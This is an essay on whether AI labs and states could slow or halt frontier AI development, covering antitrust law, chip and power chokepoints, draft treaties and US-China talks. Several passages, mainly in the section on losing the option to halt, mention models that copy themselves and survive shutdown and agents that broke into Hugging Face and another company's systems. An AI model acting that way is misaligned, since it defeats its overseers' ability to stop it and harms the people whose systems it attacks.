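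Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI has promised a scheme similar to the METR one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz thinks the labs have not fully kept their promise, because companies that want to be open still have trade secrets to protect.

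A separate METR review shows the value and limits of such access. METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, up to late October, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's team disagreed about some details. About a third of the data predates Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't show that he ignored his own advice, but it gives no sign that Anthropic had begun to slow down.

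Anthropic redacted much of that review. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that details of what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a serious problem for any scheme based on assurance, because the information that would best convince a rival is often information the rival could use. An evaluator could read the secrets and publish only a conclusion, but the rival would then have to trust an evaluator chosen by the company being inspected.

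The second step has produced proposals but no agreement. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also acted on its own, postponing pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before its research on making future models more capable uses any new model that advances the frontier. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

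A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the labs to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. It has decided to publish its progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

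Publishing the figures could give rivals some assurance about OpenAI's pace. But perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so the labs would need to use the same test to compare results. They would also have to choose between limiting time, as Anthropic's waiting period does, and limiting capability, as OpenAI's thresholds do.

### Which game are the labs playing?

The labs mostly talk as if they were in the shared-danger game. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. But a lab in the rivalry game would have good reason to say the same. Continued racing doesn't show which game the labs are in, because labs that distrust each other race in both.

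A lab's behavior when a competitor holds back is more revealing. Anthropic released two models during OpenAI's September pause, but it had probably finished them before the pause began, so the releases may not be a sign of rivalry.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain, because neither game predicts that a lab will pace without a sign that others will follow. A short delay may harm a lab less than the table assumes, and may also bring it some benefit, such as better protection against theft. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, but still concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as harmful.

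The same article argues that no outsider can check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin. It concedes that Anthropic's prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. METR's staff may be able to confirm the date from inside the company, which is the kind of check embedded evaluators are supposed to provide.

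A long delay would set a lab back far more than a short one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports that Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The labs therefore probably face something like the shared-danger game for a delay of a few weeks and the rivalry game for a delay of a year. Evaluators might be enough to support the short delay, but the long one would need penalties much larger than the $1 million maximum in California's safety law.

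Amodei seems to have reached a similar view. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he now considers legislation the only way to ensure that companies comply widely.

The labs could begin without a law by following Schelling's advice to split a risky exchange into small steps. One lab could delay a training run by two weeks, let an evaluator confirm it, and delay again only if a rival did the same. Neither would ever risk losing more than two weeks to the other. But such an agreement might be illegal.

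### The antitrust problem

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The government can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

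Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that agreed to delay better models because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. European law is more explicit, and forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required.

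The labs' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Each may decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects others to follow. They may lobby together for a law that binds them all. Sharing warnings about jailbreaks or writing a common safety test is usually defensible if the process is open and does not shut out competitors. Promising each other not to train a stronger model before a certain date is much riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy. Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust as an obstacle in 2023, and suggested that a third party could reduce the problem by passing warnings between the labs. That would help the labs share information, but it would not make an agreed limit on output lawful.

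Companies can first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. A favourable letter would help the labs, but it wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing, and the department could later change its mind. If joint research ventures notify the government in advance, another law reduces the damages they may have to pay, but it doesn't permit them to limit output.

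The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use to make Anthropic supply Claude, offers stronger protection against antitrust claims. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow these agreements can cite them as a defence against such claims. Trump's first administration used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It could in principle cover a joint slowdown if the president found that national defence required one.

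A joint slowdown seems unlikely under Trump, who rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). David Sacks, a former adviser, has said that the labs should expect no antitrust waiver. He can't bind anyone in that capacity, but his statement fits the president's position.

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem. If Congress made every frontier developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, the labs would not need to make an agreement that antitrust law forbids. Asking Congress for such a law is therefore the labs' safest way to slow down together.

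### Objections to a joint slowdown

Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model, ETV Bharat reported. Individual decisions like this reduce the need for an agreement only if every company can be relied on to recognise a dangerous product and hold it back.

Other critics distrust the people who would run a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. An agreement that held everyone back equally would protect whoever was ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He later called for legislation, which would address the complaint about self-policing, but a law could preserve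 the leader's advantage too.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, makes a similar complaint about the legislation. Responding to Amodei's November essay, he argued that rules written for labs with many lawyers would help those labs keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also objected that Amodei had written pages about making AI behave as intended but nothing about making the officials who could switch it off behave as intended. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier could hurt a challenger that was about to catch up, especially one with less money to last through the wait, but it would hardly affect a start-up that builds on other companies' models.

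Supporters of open-weight models worry about who would control access to AI. The AI Daily Brief quotes a post accusing Amodei of failing to see the danger of concentrating that control. Another post claims that an open model, GLM 5.2, helped save Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents. If so, limiting open models could also weaken defenders. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open models, but the 2023 scheme would have barred participants from publishing the weights of frontier models.

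Open models also make an agreement harder to sustain. Axios reports that Chinese developers' open models are closing the gap with American ones. An agreement among the American labs to wait would not bind those developers, so they could keep training.

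## Could states halt frontier development across borders?

An American law could make OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, but it would not bind a developer in China. A halt in both countries would need both governments to agree, and each would want to check that the other was complying. Such a halt is probably physically feasible for now, because frontier training takes huge numbers of chips that few factories can make. But neither government has offered to limit training.

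### Who controls the chips

| What training needs | Main suppliers | Who could refuse it | How soon a refusal would slow training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML | The Netherlands, and the United States through American parts | Years, or months if ASML also stopped repairs |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | Months |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States | Months |
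| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | The United States | Months |
| Electricity | Power companies | National and local authorities | At once for a running site, months or years for a planned one |

The times are rough estimates. They are long for chips because a refusal to supply them affects only new deliveries. If TSMC stopped deliveries tomorrow, a developer with 500,000 chips could still start five simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each. Cloud companies generally expect to use their chips for five or six years, so a refusal would stop the growth of computing power long before it reduced what developers already have.

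American export controls suggest that withholding chips works slowly. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, yet *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This is weak evidence about a complete refusal to supply computing power, because Chinese companies have been able to buy weaker chips legally, smuggle better ones and rent computing power abroad.

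The Commerce Department acted against such rentals on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If it catches up, Washington will lose much of this leverage.

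To stop Nvidia from supplying American developers, the US government would need a law other than export controls.

### Texas and the power supply

Electricity is the only item in the table that chips need every second, so cutting it off would stop training immediately. It would also stop the models running in the same building for customers.

In 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its grid. Such a pause can delay a new data centre and any training planned there, but it does not affect sites that already have power or sites in other states. A developer may also be able to generate its own electricity, as xAI did when it ran gas turbines next to its Memphis data centre while waiting for more power from the grid.

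Texas has some power over sites that are already connected. Under a 2025 state law, the grid operator can disconnect very large new users when it has to ration electricity. The legislature could in principle pass another law to use the same switches against dangerous training, but developers would then have good reason to build elsewhere, which they could do fairly quickly. Finke cites one frontier data centre that took about four months to build, and a planned one of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, that should take 12 months. A local refusal might therefore delay a developer by less than a year unless other places refused too.

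### A draft agreement between states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks until it can be built safely. It would work as follows:

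1. A ceiling on training. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, after a review of the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³.
2. Monitored sites. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored data centres. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
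3. Tracked production. States would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and use company records, intelligence and electricity data to find existing ones.
4. Limits on research. States would ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations.
5. Mutual inspection. The United States and China would each check the other's compliance, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. They would respond to violations with sanctions at first and, if necessary, with action to disrupt the project.

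Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the ceiling allows. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could not train new ones at anything close to the present scale.

The first two rules support each other, because a group that stayed within the limit for unmonitored chips would need years to break the training rule. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training ceiling.

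The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could not easily sign because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. No court could force the United States or China to comply, so the agreement would hold only while each feared the other's response or the technology itself.

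### Hidden sites and better algorithms

A secret project could break the rules with relatively few chips. About 325 H100s could reach the ceiling in three months, at a cost of about $10 million. A government could hide that many in an ordinary building, and inspectors would probably miss some sites of this size.

A run on today's frontier scale would be much harder to hide. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that such a run may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In three months, 100,000 H100s could perform about 300 times as many operations as the ceiling allows, but they would need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity. Satellite images, grid records and chip sales would offer clues to a site that large. Inspectors can miss a small site without much danger as long as nobody can build a dangerous model there.

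But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to build today would take about 410 in five years. At the fastest rate, the number would fall to 410 in 16 months. A hidden site could hold that many chips, which is why Scher and colleagues want to limit research as well as chips.

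The estimates probably overstate progress during a halt, because researchers would no longer be free to test new algorithms on large clusters. But research is harder to inspect than a data centre. A researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of its secret laboratories too. Barnett thinks a large programme would still be hard to hide, because few people can advance the frontier and others would notice if many of them disappeared from public work.

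### When would the halt end?

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until the danger had passed, which they say could take decades. They suggest that the conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and wide agreement among experts that the methods would work on much more capable systems. The council could raise the ceiling only if both its members, the United States and China, agreed, so either could prolong the halt.

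Finke proposes a fixed five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which states could safely raise the ceiling, taking account of uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any country could leave sooner, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

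| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length | As long as the danger lasts | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who sets the conditions for ending it | The parties, with some conditions suggested in advance | A new organisation proposes them and the parties decide |
| What happens if the parties disagree | The ceiling stays | The agreement may end |

Governments would find Finke's version easier to sign because they would know they could get out. Finke compared nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none defined a result that would fulfil the treaty's purpose and so end it. Most instead let a country leave. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

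The four-month notice period matches the shortest time needed to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. It would protect members less from each other, because the United States and China would already have the chips and could start a forbidden training run as soon as the notice expired.

A short term also gives developers a reason to wait out the limit. They could prepare for its end and lobby against an extension. Finke acknowledges that a ceiling on computing alone would not stop progress. If algorithms improved threefold each year, after five years a training run at the MIRI ceiling would achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computing at the start. Finke's proposal would therefore slow AI more than halt it, unless the parties also limited research.

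### Could governments lose the option to halt?

Barnett argues that governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. His August 2026 paper lists fifteen causes in four groups, and he considers five of the causes almost impossible to reverse. He also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so his paper is not independent support for it.

The first group of dangers is that governments might be unable to find existing chips, track new ones, or trust the equipment that monitors them. Existing chips are already becoming harder to find, because smaller countries are acquiring more of them and smuggled chips leave few records. But most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. Governments seem less likely to lose track of new production soon, since new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. China's growing chip industry is a more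 realistic problem, although an agreement that included China would also cover its factories. If monitoring equipment failed, states could switch off the chips and let their rivals check, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

The second group would make a ceiling on training less useful. It consists of training spread across many small sites, better algorithms, new methods that need much less computing, and a failure to control research. Developers continue to publish work on distributed training, but secret sites would still have to exchange data, which might expose them. Progress in algorithms is the clearest threat, since it is already happening and discoveries can't be taken back once researchers know them. New methods are harder to predict. Developers can already improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer, but doing this on a large scale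 still takes many chips. Limits on research would fail faster if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The third group concerns dangerous models that already exist. A developer might train such a model, its weights might spread, or it might learn to copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites.

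Some models may already be dangerous by Barnett's definition, which includes models that substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for speeding up AI development. If that rating is enough to meet the definition, a regime that monitors only training is already too weak. But OpenAI has not published the model's weights, so it probably runs mainly in large data centres that inspectors could find. A leak of the weights would be much harder to reverse. There is less evidence that a model can survive on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another company's systems, but a model of the kind Barnett fears would also have to obtain computers and keep itself running on them.

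The last group of obstacles is political. Society might come to depend on AI, developers might gain too much influence, states might refuse inspections or fail to punish violations, and relations between the major powers might worsen. Economic dependence is already a serious obstacle. Most American voters expect AI to do more harm than good, so public enthusiasm is not a serious obstacle, and the industry's campaign spending has had mixed results. States could change their minds about inspections or punishment fairly quickly after a frightening incident, but a war between the United States and China would make any agreement close to impossible.

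So the option to halt is probably narrowing, mainly because of better algorithms and more capable models, but Barnett cannot say when it will disappear and admits that there are no clear points of no return. That makes his warning hard to disprove, because he could give the same advice in any year. However, his first steps are modest compared with a halt. Governments would talk to each other, track chips, keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and require developers to report dangerous abilities.

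He is also describing the loss of the option of a strict, lasting halt that rivals could verify. After many of these changes, governments that accept less certainty could still delay releases or slow the largest training runs.

### What a halt would cost

The inspectors would need to know where chips are, what runs on them and what researchers are working on. A government could use the same information to watch its critics or favour a friendly company. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. Their argument depends on superintelligence being fairly close, and anyone who doubts that will see little to justify the new surveillance. Narrow legal powers and published rules would help, but citizens in China would have little chance of enforcing them.

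A halt would also delay benefits. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But better general models may help with diseases or energy in ways that a specialised system can't. The lost benefits would grow each year, so this is a much stronger objection to a halt of several decades than to one of two years.

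A halt in training would also favour the United States. American companies could keep using better models while Chinese companies could not train equivalents, so a gap of seven months might last for decades. The United States could probably also restart faster if the agreement collapsed, because most AI chips are in American data centres. China would have good reason to demand something in return, perhaps access to American models.

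Many Americans would object for the opposite reason. Scher and colleagues say the agreement would give up the US technological lead, since American companies could no longer extend it. But continuing alone would not guarantee a lasting lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

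### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from groups outside government control. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations.

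After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. Neither includes a limit on training.

The incident channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a warning. But he says both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The US government is still only considering a national reporting requirement, so it might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

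In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would help them understand each other's methods but would not oblige either to hold back a model that failed a test.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Such an agreement would restrict how armies use AI, but not how capable it becomes. Officials had planned another session of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether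 they held one separately from the summit.

News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that, on the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Bessent also said that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration is therefore unlikely to give up that lead in a treaty.

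China sounds more willing to cooperate. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and it regularly calls for joint work on safety. But it has not publicly offered to cap its own training, and a cap would leave it behind. It also objects to American chip controls, and days before the summit it threatened to retaliate against the November rule, according to The Business Times' *Xi warns against ‘rampant’ protectionism ahead of Trump talks*. A government trying to get more chips may well support safety talks but reject limits on how it uses those chips.

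Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026.

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a halt in stages, beginning with openness and trust-building measures. The dialogue and the incident channel fit the first stage. Trump and Xi could go further when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they also need to settle their trade truce before it expires on 10 January.

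### What smaller states could do alone

Taiwan could do the most damage to the supply of new chips. If it blocked TSMC's exports, deliveries would stop within months, and TSMC's factory in Arizona could not replace them quickly. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, so it would risk its security by slowing down America's most valued industry.

South Korea could restrict the high-speed memory that AI chips need, though Micron, an American company, would continue to make some. The Netherlands could refuse to license exports of ASML's best chip-making machines, as it already does for China, but a refusal would have little effect on training in the first year because chip makers would keep using the machines they have. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials, so it could also slow production once factories had used up their stocks. None of these countries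 could shut down data centres in the United States or China.

States trying to halt development abroad would also have to withstand retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars and other products. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers warned that they would run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks.

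Several suppliers acting together would be harder to punish, but they are now cooperating to support the AI industry. On 15 November, Japan and South Korea joined the United States and seven other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and strengthening supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The same group could in theory restrict supplies to developers that refused inspections, but the United States would have to agree to restrict its own.
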